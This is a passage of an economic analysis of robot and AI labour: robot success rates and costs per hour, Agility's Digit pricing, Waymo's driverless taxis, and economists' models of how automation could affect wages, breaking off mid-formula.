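The robots that already do paid work tend to have success rates in the bottom rows of the table. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. One of these is Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stores and retrieves goods as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. When it can't handle an item, it calls a person. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which also does paid work, unloads heavy boxes from containers and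 appears to be faster than people.

Both machines reach this level by doing only part of a warehouse worker's job. Vulcan can barely move from its spot and works in an area without people, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right container. Figure's humanoid attempted something closer to a whole job. In a one-hour test, it handled boxes and soft packages on conveyor belts, turning them so a scanner could read the barcodes. It got about 95% of them right but took roughly four times as long as an average worker.

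Towels and napkins are among the easier soft objects for robots to handle because they are flat and nearly identical. DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with 99.4% success, and the company's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients. Rivière and Denain estimate that the napkin robot worked at about 60% of human speed. The robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, so their estimate implies that a person takes about a minute per napkin. A practised laundry worker is probably much faster, unless the fold was elaborate.

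All these robots work in places that the employer can arrange around them. Robots in homes must cope without such preparation, and few companies have shown that theirs can. Physical Intelligence is the main exception. It trained one model on data from about 104 homes and then had it tidy bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. The model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try. A later model folded 50 items of laundry it had not seen before in a new home.

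Robots also struggle in workplaces that nobody has rearranged for them. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses in eight-hour shifts for more than six months. The company acknowledges that a person often had to take over by remote control in unusual situations, and its robot took about ten times as long as a person to take out the rubbish. In February, no robot could clean a whole kitchen, and none had demonstrated more than parts of assembling flat-pack furniture. DeepMind's November model may have narrowed these gaps, but the Mercedes trial doesn't test whether it has, because the brackets and bins at a car plant are the same every day.

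Robots must also be able to take on new tasks. A supervisor can tell a warehouse worker that returns go on the blue pallets today, and the worker will do it. Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, but a new skill usually requires new demonstrations. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of demonstrations for most of the household tasks it tried. At the warehouse worker's $34 an hour, nine hours would cost only about $300, excluding engineers' time.

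The cost rises when the task varies. Holson estimates that each step toward handling new conditions, such as a different table, different lighting or a different sock, takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps would increase nine hours of demonstrations to 900, which would cost about $31,000 for one task. A company that sells thousands of robots can easily spread that cost over its customers, but a single warehouse with an unusual product would have to pay all of it.

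### Whether humanoids will learn to use their hands

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the most prominent sceptic. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however many billions investors spend on training them. He reasons that human skill with objects depends on touch, so robots that learn from video of people's hands miss the most important information. More video wouldn't help, because video doesn't record forces. Brooks later predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

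Holson held a milder version of this view, and in September 2025 he tested it by publishing 15 household challenges for robots. He thought several would require a sense of force, such as turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 with robots that had no force sensors. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the rubber on its fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer the force from that. A camera that is close enough can therefore capture some of the information Brooks considers missing.

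A robot can complete a challenge without being reliable or fast at it. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's success rate on these tasks averaged about 52%, and that its robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. They suspect it had trained on those particular locks, because it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. He notes that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

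DeepMind's results also fit part of Brooks's argument. With simple two-fingered grippers, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at 74% of general pick-and-place attempts and 90% of precise insertions, far above most of its results with five-fingered hands. The battery maker CATL offers some contrary evidence. It says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. The task is delicate, but the product is the same every time.

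On this evidence, Brooks's claim that cameras can't replace touch looks weaker than it did in 2025, but his forecast about robots in practical use could easily be right. The forecast matters less to employers than it may seem, because some useful robots, such as Vulcan and Stretch, have nothing like human hands. A warehouse that only needs boxes moved doesn't need a robot that can find a key in a pocket. Robots' limited dexterity therefore protects electricians and care workers much more than people who move freight.

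People also disagree about whether robots need legs. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot (Edwards, 2025, *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*). A two-legged robot has to swing its legs hard and fast to keep its balance, and it falls if it loses power. When a 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 90 centimetres up falls, it releases about as much energy as a bowling ball dropped from a third-floor window. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base. GM is testing machines with arms and hands but no legs, and its product chief, Sterling Anderson, says it isn't clear that legs are useful in a factory (Carscoops).

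The usual argument for humanoid robots is that they fit into places built for people, including those with stairs. Developers have worked on making them stop safely, as Agility has with Digit. Squatting is a sensible way for a robot to respond when a situation confuses it, but it requires power and balance, so it doesn't help a robot that has lost either. Until someone solves this, many employers will have to keep walking robots away from their staff, which rules out much of the work that legs were meant to make possible.

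### Waymo's cars as the most advanced case

Driving a taxi is physical work, but it requires moving through a space without hitting anything and almost no handling of objects. Rivière and Denain find that navigation is the most mature robot ability because it involves so little contact. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has taken it furthest. In November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

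Waymo found that its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. The company did the analysis itself and chose the comparison, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a good deal. Few other robots have a record this long in places full of people who haven't agreed to work with them.

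Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one may be present in all of them, and a whole fleet can lose the use of freeways on the same day, whereas a human driver who made the same mistake would have lost only their own licence. A company that replaces its drivers with one system has to plan for such a suspension, because it no longer employs anyone who could take over.

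Driverless cars also need people. Remote staff provide guidance when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, while others clean, charge and repair the fleet. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make a profit. If a human driver costs $34 an hour, like the warehouse worker, and averages 15 miles an hour in city traffic, the driver costs $2.27 a mile. Remote help at the same hourly rate costs 11 cents a mile if each employee covers 20 cars, but $1.13 a mile, half the cost of the driver, if each employee covers only two.

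The number of cars one remote employee can cover depends on how often the cars request help. If each request takes two minutes, and the employee has to be free half the time so that cars don't wait long in traffic, one employee can answer 15 requests an hour. If that employee covers 20 cars, each car can request help about once every 20 miles. Cars that need help every two miles would require ten times as many remote employees, whose pay would use up half of what the company saves on drivers.

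## How cheap a robot must be

A robot's owner has to spread its costs, including remote help, over the hours it works. An office that rents AI by the token pays little when there is no work, but a robot costs almost as much when it is idle as when it is moving boxes.

### The cost of an hour of robot work

An employer can work out the cost of running a robot for an hour like this:

cost per robot hour = (price + installation) ÷ useful hours over the robot's life + hourly cost of power, maintenance, software and supervision

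For a leased robot, the lease payments replace the price. Useful hours are those the robot spends on work that the employer would otherwise pay a person to do, so charging and waiting don't count. Because a robot may get less done in an hour than a person, the employer then has to adjust for its speed:

cost per human-equivalent hour = cost per robot hour ÷ robot's output relative to a person's

Suppose a $90,000 robot lasts five years and works 2,000 hours a year. The hardware costs $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses might bring the total to $12. If the robot works at half a person's pace, the work a person does in an hour costs $24. If the robot is also used for only 1,000 hours a year, the hardware alone costs $36 for the same work, more than the $34 an hour a warehouse worker costs.

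Electricity hardly affects the result, since a robot drawing one kilowatt would use well under a dollar's worth an hour. Supervision can matter more, adding about $4 an hour for a robot that needs 12% of a worker's time, like the picking robot with a 96% success rate.

### Why estimates run from $2 to more than $35

The $90,000 example comes from *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), a Fortune commentary that compares three published figures for a robot's hourly cost: $2 from the consulting firm Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan, and more than $35 from early industrial deployments. The commentary, which Minevich wrote with the venture investor Navin Chaddha, argues that robot companies should sell work instead of machines, so its numbers are worth checking against their sources.

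The $2 an hour is a projection. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) pairs it with advanced humanoids that would sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. The firm's press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes the $2 as running costs. Minevich lists these as energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, excluding the purchase or lease. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, includes depreciation in the $2 but excludes the purchase. These claims contradict each other because depreciation is the purchase price spread over time.

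Leaving out the purchase price matters less than it seems if the robot costs only $25,000. Spread over five years of one-shift work, that price adds $2.50 an hour, for a total of $4.50. A $200,000 robot would add $20 an hour. The bigger problem with the $2 figure is that employers can't yet buy the robot it is based on.

Minevich doesn't break down JPMorgan's $10 to $12. Komo's *Humanoid Robotics* gives the same range as the current operating cost of Digit, Agility Robotics' warehouse humanoid. That would roughly fit the $240,000 Agility expects to spend on building, installing and servicing each robot over five years, which is $12 an hour on two shifts. If the range comes from these expenses, it is Agility's cost before profit, and customers pay more.

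The figures above $35 are for robots that work few hours and need a lot of human help. The market research firm IDTechEx expects robots that work long hours to cost less than $5 an hour by around 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*.

Assumptions about output widen the range further. JPMorgan estimates that about two humanoids are currently needed to match one worker, which turns its $10 to $12 into $20 to $24 per human-equivalent hour. OODA Loop reports that Morgan Stanley estimated one humanoid at $5 an hour could do the work of two people at $25. That is $2.50 per human-equivalent hour, about a ninth of JPMorgan's figure. Morgan Stanley may have been counting a robot that works two shifts as two people. If so, the $5 should not be halved, because an hourly cost already accounts for the longer day.

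### What Agility charges for Digit

The most detailed public prices for a working humanoid come from Agility's filing for its 2026 merger with a listed shell company. Customers can buy the new fifth-generation Digit for about $200,000 or lease it for $8,500 a month (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The lease includes software and maintenance, which buyers pay for separately.

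| | Bought | Leased |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $200,000 | $102,000 a year |
| Deployment fee | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Software and maintenance | $36,000 a year | Included |
| Total over five years | $400,000 | $535,000 |
| Cost per hour at 2,000 hours a year | $40 | $54 |
| Cost per hour at 4,000 hours a year | $20 | $27 |

Press accounts put the cost of a robot working a single shift at either $40 or $51 an hour. Both figures are right, because the $40 is for a bought robot and the $51 is for a leased one that works 40 hours a week all year, or 2,080 hours instead of 2,000.

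Leasing costs $135,000 more over five years, but it protects a customer who isn't sure the robot will be useful for that long. After two years, leasing would have cost $229,000 and buying $292,000. After three years the totals are almost equal, but the buyer still has a robot to use or sell.

Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour. If we round that to $30, a purchased Digit that works as fast as the person breaks even at about 2,700 hours a year, somewhat more than one shift. If it takes two robots to match one worker, the break-even point rises to about 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours every day. If those robots are leased, it rises to more than 19 hours a day.

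Digit can work up to 20 hours a day, according to GeekWire, so even the leased robots could just about break even on paper. But at a third of human pace, even a bought Digit would need to work nearly 22 hours a day. Measured against the warehouse worker's $34, a robot needs slightly fewer hours to break even, about 2,400 at human pace and 4,700 at half pace.

Agility's own projection is far more favourable. It expects a buyer to recover the initial investment in 1.1 years, according to 虎嗅网's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The company assumes that Digit works 120 hours a week and that each hour replaces an hour of human work. That labour is worth about $190,000 in the first year, nearly the price of the robot.

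The 1.1-year payback leaves out the costs of deployment, software and maintenance. Including them lengthens it to 1.4 years, which would still be excellent. Halving the robot's output lengthens it to 3.7 years. If the robot worked only one shift, the payback would take eight years even at full human pace, longer than the five years Agility expects the robot to last.

Few customers have paid these prices so far. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) found only one sale in the filing with a stated price, five robots at $210,000 each, and the buyer was an investor in Agility. The company also has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, or about $100,000 per robot per year. This is close to the lease price, but the customer has financial ties to Agility, receives rights to buy its shares as the robots go into service, and can hold back if Digit misses agreed milestones.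 The order is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary warehouse would pay.

### How long robots work and how long they last

Digits had worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites by May 2026. Agility hasn't published the number of robots at each site over that time, so the hours per robot are uncertain. 凤凰网's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) assumes three to five robots per site, working for one to two years, and gets 720 to 2,400 hours per robot per year. Its central estimate is about 1,300 hours, or 15% of the year. At that rate, a Digit bought at the new price would cost $61 an hour before any adjustment for speed.

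The best-documented site is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Digit robots there took about 17 months to move 100,000 totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods. That is fewer than 200 a day for the whole site, which 凤凰网 estimates is about what one person moves in a shift. Agility's investor slides list three robots there, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The low total doesn't prove that Digit is slow, because the robots may have had few totes to move, but idle time raises the cost per tote just as slow work does.

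GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company hasn't yet made a return on humanoids but expects to in a couple of years. GXO has still agreed to put Digits in two more warehouses, and in November it signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots. 凤凰网 argues that GXO is paying to gain experience before the robots improve. If that is right, orders for humanoids reflect what customers expect from future models and are little evidence of whether today's robots save money.

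Batteries used to limit a robot's working hours. The previous Digit ran for about four hours and then took two hours to charge, so it could work at most 16 hours a day. The new one runs for only 90 minutes but charges in nine minutes, so it can work more than 20 hours a day. The harder problem is finding enough work to fill those hours. Figure's humanoids at BMW were scheduled for ten hours a day from Monday to Friday, or 2,600 hours a year. On that schedule, a robot at Digit's price would barely break even if it worked as fast as a person, and the robots at BMW were slower. Sankar points out that a warehouse may run only one shift in February, even if the robot could work longer.

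The five-year life is also an assumption. In 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off a group of assets, mostly deployed robots, leaving the group valued at $15.9 million. The filing doesn't identify which assets lost value, but Sankar suspects that Agility retired older robots early. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use. If a purchased Digit lasted three years instead of five, it would cost about $55 an hour on one shift.

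Robots can also take months to become productive. Six robots from the Chinese company 星动纪元 (Robotera) sort parcels at a China Post centre in Shenzhen. They had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's tests, but only about 100 at the centre, where the light was poor and the parcels were more varied. After engineers worked on site for six months, the robots reached 1,200 an hour, as many as a skilled worker, 虎嗅网 reports.

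Those engineers are part of the cost. If they cost a hypothetical $100,000, they would add about $17,000 to the cost of each of the six robots. But the company has since installed more than 100 robots at over ten centres. If the same improvements work everywhere, their cost falls to about $1,000 per robot.

### Prices and production

Humanoid prices vary more than tenfold. At the low end, the Chinese company Unitree lists its 127-centimetre-tall G1 at $16,000, according to Live in the Future. That article also estimates that a $16,000 robot working 20 hours a day for five years would cost $2.20 an hour before running costs, but those assumptions give 44 cents. The article appears to have divided the price by one year's hours instead of five years' hours.

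A low price only helps if the robot can do the job, and a small robot can't simply replace a 175-centimetre warehouse robot. *Humanoid robots*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, warns that makers' talk of prices between $20,000 and $50,000 and videos, some of them manipulated, are feeding high expectations. US employers may also be unable to buy the cheapest models, because the Federal Communications Commission has put Chinese robots on its import ban list, as Black notes.

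The cost of parts for Agility's Digit robot will rise from about $125,000 in the fourth generation to about $150,000 in the fifth, which has more sensors and safety computers. But Agility expects mass production to lower the cost to $75,000 per robot at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between those two volumes, each doubling of production would have to cut the cost by about 24%. Roland Berger's projection for 2035 requires parts that cost $11,000 per robot. If costs kept falling at the same rate, Agility would reach that level at roughly 125,000 robots a year.

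Cheaper parts alone wouldn't be enough. If parts fell to $30,000 and Agility kept the same percentage markup, Digit would sell for $40,000. With the current fees for deployment, software and maintenance, a buyer would still pay $240,000 over five years, or $24 an hour on one shift. That 80% cut in the robot's price would lower the hourly cost by only 40%, because the fees alone come to $20 an hour.

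Agility could lower those fees, because it expects to spend only about $15,000 a year on servicing each robot. With that servicing cost and no profit, the robot with $30,000 of parts would cost $12 an hour on one shift. This figure excludes Agility's research and sales costs, which the company expects to reach $175 million in 2026.

Production is growing quickly from a small base. Roland Berger counts about 16,000 humanoids built in 2025, including about 15,000 in China and 500 in North America. In February 2026 the bank UBS forecast worldwide demand for 30,000 that year, or 40,000 in its most optimistic case, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026). That forecast now looks too low, because HSBC's Helen Fang estimates that China will ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025, which would be about 45,000 if Roland Berger's count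 is right. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026.

Many of these robots don't replace anyone. Fang estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand, government and private programmes for 30%, and exhibitions and demonstrations for 20%. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot company LinkerBot, thinks buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide last year and that only a few thousand are working. Zhou says most of the others were for entertainment.

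JPMorgan expects the United States to build 300,000 to 400,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Most US makers other than Tesla are aiming for only 10,000 to 30,000 a year each (钛媒体, *摩根大通：到2030年美国人形机器人产量将达30万至40万台*), so the forecast depends heavily on Tesla. For comparison, US companies install about 37,000 industrial robots of all kinds a year.

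### When a simpler machine is cheaper

An ordinary industrial arm costs about $25,000, but fitting it into a factory costs another $50,000 to $200,000, according to Robots in Life. The installed arm can therefore cost as much as a humanoid, and the employer has to pay most of that again for the next task.

Suppose workers at a factory do 4,000 hours of work a year at $34 an hour. A fixed arm that works at human pace costs $125,000 installed and $10,000 a year to maintain, which comes to $35,000 a year over five years. Each task needs its own arm. Buying a Digit costs $80,000 a year, and it can switch between tasks. The arm's maintenance figure is invented, and the table leaves out the cost of supervising any of the machines.

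| Tasks that share the 4,000 hours | Fixed arms | One Digit at human pace | Two Digits at half pace | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 | $135,000 |
| 3 | $105,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 | $135,000 |
| 5 | $175,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 | $135,000 |

Fixed arms are by far the cheapest option for a single task. A humanoid that works as fast as a person is the cheapest once there are three tasks, as long as they don't need doing at the same time. At half that speed, humanoids are cheaper than fixed arms when there are five tasks, but people are cheaper than either. Being able to switch tasks is therefore worth a lot only if the robot is also reasonably fast.

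Roland Berger similarly concludes that humanoids add little where wheeled vehicles can already carry boxes around a factory or robot arms with cameras can pick parts. They could add more where the parts vary widely and each task is too small to justify its own machine, such as collecting the components for an assembly job. One robot might load a machine during one shift and work in the warehouse the next. Agility plans for the new Digit to unload pallets, tend machines, collect parts and inspect products, which would also give it more hours of useful work.

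Amazon's experience suggests that humanoids are least useful where specialised machines already do most of the work. The company invested in Agility in 2022 and tested Digit several times, but those trials have ended. Agility says it looks forward to working with Amazon again once the new model is out. 凤凰网 suggests the trials ended because Amazon had already arranged its warehouses around specialised machines, leaving a general robot little to do. Amazon hasn't confirmed this, but the explanation fits the table, because a company with enough work of one kind can keep a specialised machine busy all day.

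Robots with a narrow job can pay for themselves quickly. According to Nexithon Technologies, the Chinese company Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric for sewing with a 97% success rate, and Aitu estimates that they pay for themselves in 18 months.

An arm on a wheeled base can move between tasks without needing to balance, but it may not be much cheaper than a humanoid. The motors and gears that move Digit's joints make up about a quarter of the cost of its parts. If removing the legs eliminated half of them, the parts would cost about $19,000 less, which saves $2 an hour if the robot works one shift a day. Where there are no stairs, safety is a stronger argument for wheels than cost.

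### High-wage and low-wage countries

The highest price worth paying for a robot depends on the labour it replaces. Suppose a robot lasts five years, and installing and servicing it costs $90,000 over that time, as Agility expects for Digit. The table shows the most an employer could pay for the robot itself and still break even. One shift is 2,000 hours a year.

| Full labour cost per hour | One shift, half human pace | Two shifts, half human pace | Two shifts, human pace |
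|---|---|---|---|
| $34 (US warehouse worker) | $80,000 | $250,000 | $590,000 |
| $20 | $10,000 | $110,000 | $310,000 |
| $10 | Nothing | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| $5 | Nothing | Nothing | $10,000 |

If labour costs $20 an hour instead of $34, about 40% less, the affordable price of a robot that works one shift at half pace falls by almost 90%, because servicing uses up most of the saving on labour. Agility charges buyers fees that total $200,000 over five years. With those fees, even the US warehouse would lose money on a free robot that worked one shift at half pace.

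The table doesn't account for the lower wages of technicians in poorer countries, which would let employers there pay more for a robot. If installation and servicing cost a third as much, an employer paying workers $10 an hour could afford a $20,000 robot working one shift at half pace, instead of no robot at all.

Robots may also be cheaper where wages are lower. China's labour costs are below those of the United States, though they are growing faster, and Chinese companies build nearly all the world's humanoids. Suppose a Chinese factory could buy a capable robot for $25,000 and run it for two shifts at half human pace. Even with servicing at Agility's cost, a human-equivalent hour would cost $11.50. A US warehouse that bought a Digit and ran it the same way would pay $40 for the same hour, $6 more than the worker costs.

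## Whether cheaper machines make human labour worth less

Workers who lose a job to a machine can usually find other work. According to Epoch AI's essay on wages, average pay rose through two centuries of automation, and high unemployment never became permanent. The worry about AI is that it could take over that other work too.

That worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Machines can do every task that people are paid for.
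2. Companies can produce more computing power and robots cheaply, in whatever quantity they want.
3. No task needs a human being as such.

If all three are true, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, so the machine's cost is a ceiling on wages. In the invoice example, an hour's worth of a bookkeeper's work costs about $2.30 in tokens but about $12 in total at the large firm, mostly because a person reviews each invoice. The ceiling stays well above the token cost for as long as that review is necessary.

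Machines can't yet do every computer-based or physical task. The best-paid task a person can do also sets the ceiling on their wage, so automating bookkeeping doesn't cap bookkeepers' pay if they can earn more in other work.

The assumption that machines can be multiplied cheaply is much closer to the truth for computing than for robots. According to Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the price of a given AI task halves every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, a halving every 13 years.

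Some work needs a human, such as sitting as a judge where the law requires a human judge. The effect on wages in general depends on how much of this work there is.

### Comparative advantage with two tasks

The usual reply to the argument is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend an hour on accounts or on phone calls to suppliers:

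| | Accounts per hour | Calls per hour | Accounts given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Person | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The machine is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten accounts for every call it makes, while the person gives up only one. Because the person gives up less for each call, the person has a comparative advantage in making calls.

Suppose a firm has one hour of machine time and one hour of a person's time, and needs three calls made. If the machine makes the calls, they take half its hour. It gets through 30 accounts in the other half and the person gets through 3, for a total of 33. If the person spends the hour on the calls instead, the machine gets through 60 accounts. The firm gets more done when the person makes the calls, even though the machine makes them twice as fast.

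The person is useful, but the firm won't pay more for their work than it would cost to rent the machine time they free. An hour of the person's calls frees half an hour of machine time. If the firm can rent another machine for $4 an hour, that half hour costs $2, so it will pay at most $2 for the person's hour, including benefits and overhead. If those take the same share as they did for the bookkeeper, that leaves a wage of about $1.14. Where the minimum wage is higher, the firm will rent the machine and the person will have no job.

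Epoch AI makes the same objection. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trading, but the person's gain can be too small to buy enough food.

### When computing power is scarce

The $2 ceiling depends on the $4 rent. If every machine is already busy with work worth $100 an hour, freeing half an hour of machine time is worth $50, so a person with the same skills can earn up to that much. People can therefore be well paid even if machines are better at everything, as long as machines are scarce.

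High rents also give companies a reason to build more machines. Korinek and Suh model what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do a new group of tasks before enough computing power has been built to run it. At first, wages for those tasks match the rent on the scarce computing power that could do the same work. As companies add computing power, both fall until people have left those tasks. Wages then recover, but only because machines still can't do other tasks.

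A wage of $2 wouldn't necessarily mean poverty. If cheap machines cut all prices to a twentieth, $2 would buy what $40 buys now. Manufactured goods might well get that cheap, but rent probably wouldn't, because the supply of land is essentially fixed. Economists' models of very capable AI differ largely in their assumptions about what stays scarce.

### Wages when the limit on automation keeps rising

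Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a limit that rises exponentially. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another.

Automation then pulls wages in two directions. It raises output, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people used to do, and this makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds people into fewer tasks. Eventually there are so many people for each remaining task that some of them have to work alongside machines, and from then on everyone earns only what a machine earns. This happens when

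share of tasks automated = K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. If the two are equal, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten times as much capital, wages climb until machines can do more than 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Rising wages during the early years of AI are therefore poor evidence that they will keep rising.

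What happens in the long run depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it doesn't, some tasks always remain, and wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh's formula and parameter values imply these outcomes:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | Grow 2% a year |
| 9% | Grow 18% a year, the fastest possible |
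| 15% | Grow 6% a year |
| More than 18% | Fall to what a machine earns |

If human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people invest. When full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three years. Output then grows 18% a year, but the parameter values imply that wages settle at about 36% of their starting level. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse in that case too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

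A human brain can do only a finite amount of computing, so a maximum seems likely, though it may be far off. Korinek and Suh find that if AI speeds up research, technological progress can raise wages again even after they collapse, because it makes both people and machines more productive.

### Labour's shrinking share

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The paper separates work by whether economic growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow indefinitely without more of the remaining work, which an earlier draft calls accessory work, giving fine dining, crafts and possibly academic economics as examples.

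Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose machines built more factories every year while a fixed number of people did all the repairs. The shortage of repairs would hold up everything else, and their price would rise sharply until it became worthwhile to use computing power for repairs too. People could still do repairs, but the cost of the computing power they saved would set their pay. Accessory work might stay entirely human, but its pay is also limited to the cost of the computing power that could replace it, because above that level automation would be cheaper.

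Total output keeps growing with computing power while wages stay below the ceiling, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo puts a brain at roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together at about 10²¹, which would make them equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match 8 billion people, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. Labour's share could then be at most half. After another hundredfold increase, it could be at most 1%.

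The share could fall much sooner, because AI may need far less computing than a brain does for the same job, such as posting an invoice.

Workers can still earn a good income from a falling share of total income if the total grows. Restrepo proves that total wages never drop below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they did before. This result is more compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model than it appears. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing at all, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages after full automation equal those in an economy without any automated tasks. Today's workers already earn more because machines help them, so they could lose a great deal without falling below either baseline. Restrepo's result also applies only to total wages, so some workers could lose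 badly while others gain.

How suddenly the losses come depends on what holds automation back. If the obstacle is a shortage of computing power, wages change gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and the obstacle is know-how, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only people with that skill could do. Computer work looks closer to the second case, because running an AI usually becomes cheaper than paying a worker within a year or two of the AI being able to do the task.

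### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) presents a model in which wages depend on whether AI can work autonomously. In the model, less knowledgeable people attempt problems and take the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones, whose time is limited. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice.

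Suppose an AI can solve 42.5% of problems, and helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting one. If each solved problem is worth 1, an expert who can solve 90% of problems earns 0.9 working alone. The expert could instead supervise about 3.5 AI workers, and together they would solve 3.13 problems. Renting those AI workers costs 1.48 in total, so the expert keeps 1.65. A person who knows as much as the AI earns 0.425, the same as the rent for one AI worker, so autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people most.

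AI that can only advise doesn't compete with people for routine work. In this model it is free, because there is more computing power than people can use for advice. The least knowledgeable people gain the most from it, but the economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI. Workers as a group gain from either kind of AI.

This fairly hopeful result assumes that the AI knows less than the best experts, who would lose if it matched them, and that it never runs out of problems worth attempting. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) drops the second assumption. If there is more computing power for autonomous AI than work for it to do, some of that power stands idle and its rental price falls to zero. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed.

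Firms can prevent this by finding more work for AI. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and the AI solves 80% of those it attempts, so a well-defined problem is worth $80. If defining the problem, gathering the data and verifying the result cost $30, firms keep creating such tasks until the rent for using the AI on one problem rises to $50. People's time is then valuable again because it saves computing. If that preparation and checking cost $90 instead, firms create no new tasks and the glut continues. These costs are hard to guess, but they are unlikely to be trivial, because set-up and review were the largest parts of the machine's cost in the invoice example.

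When AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, improving it where it is weak can either lower or raise labour income. For example, settling a disputed invoice may take knowledge of both the accounts and the supplier, where the AI is better at the accounts and the person knows the supplier. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) show that the effect of AI learning about suppliers depends on how the two can work together. If each can contribute the part they know, the AI's progress replaces the person's contribution and lowers labour income. If one of them has to settle the whole dispute, the same progress can raise labour income, because the AI stops sending people disputes that they couldn't have settled either.

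### How wages could fall below subsistence

Epoch AI's pessimism comes from resources that nobody can make more of. It uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

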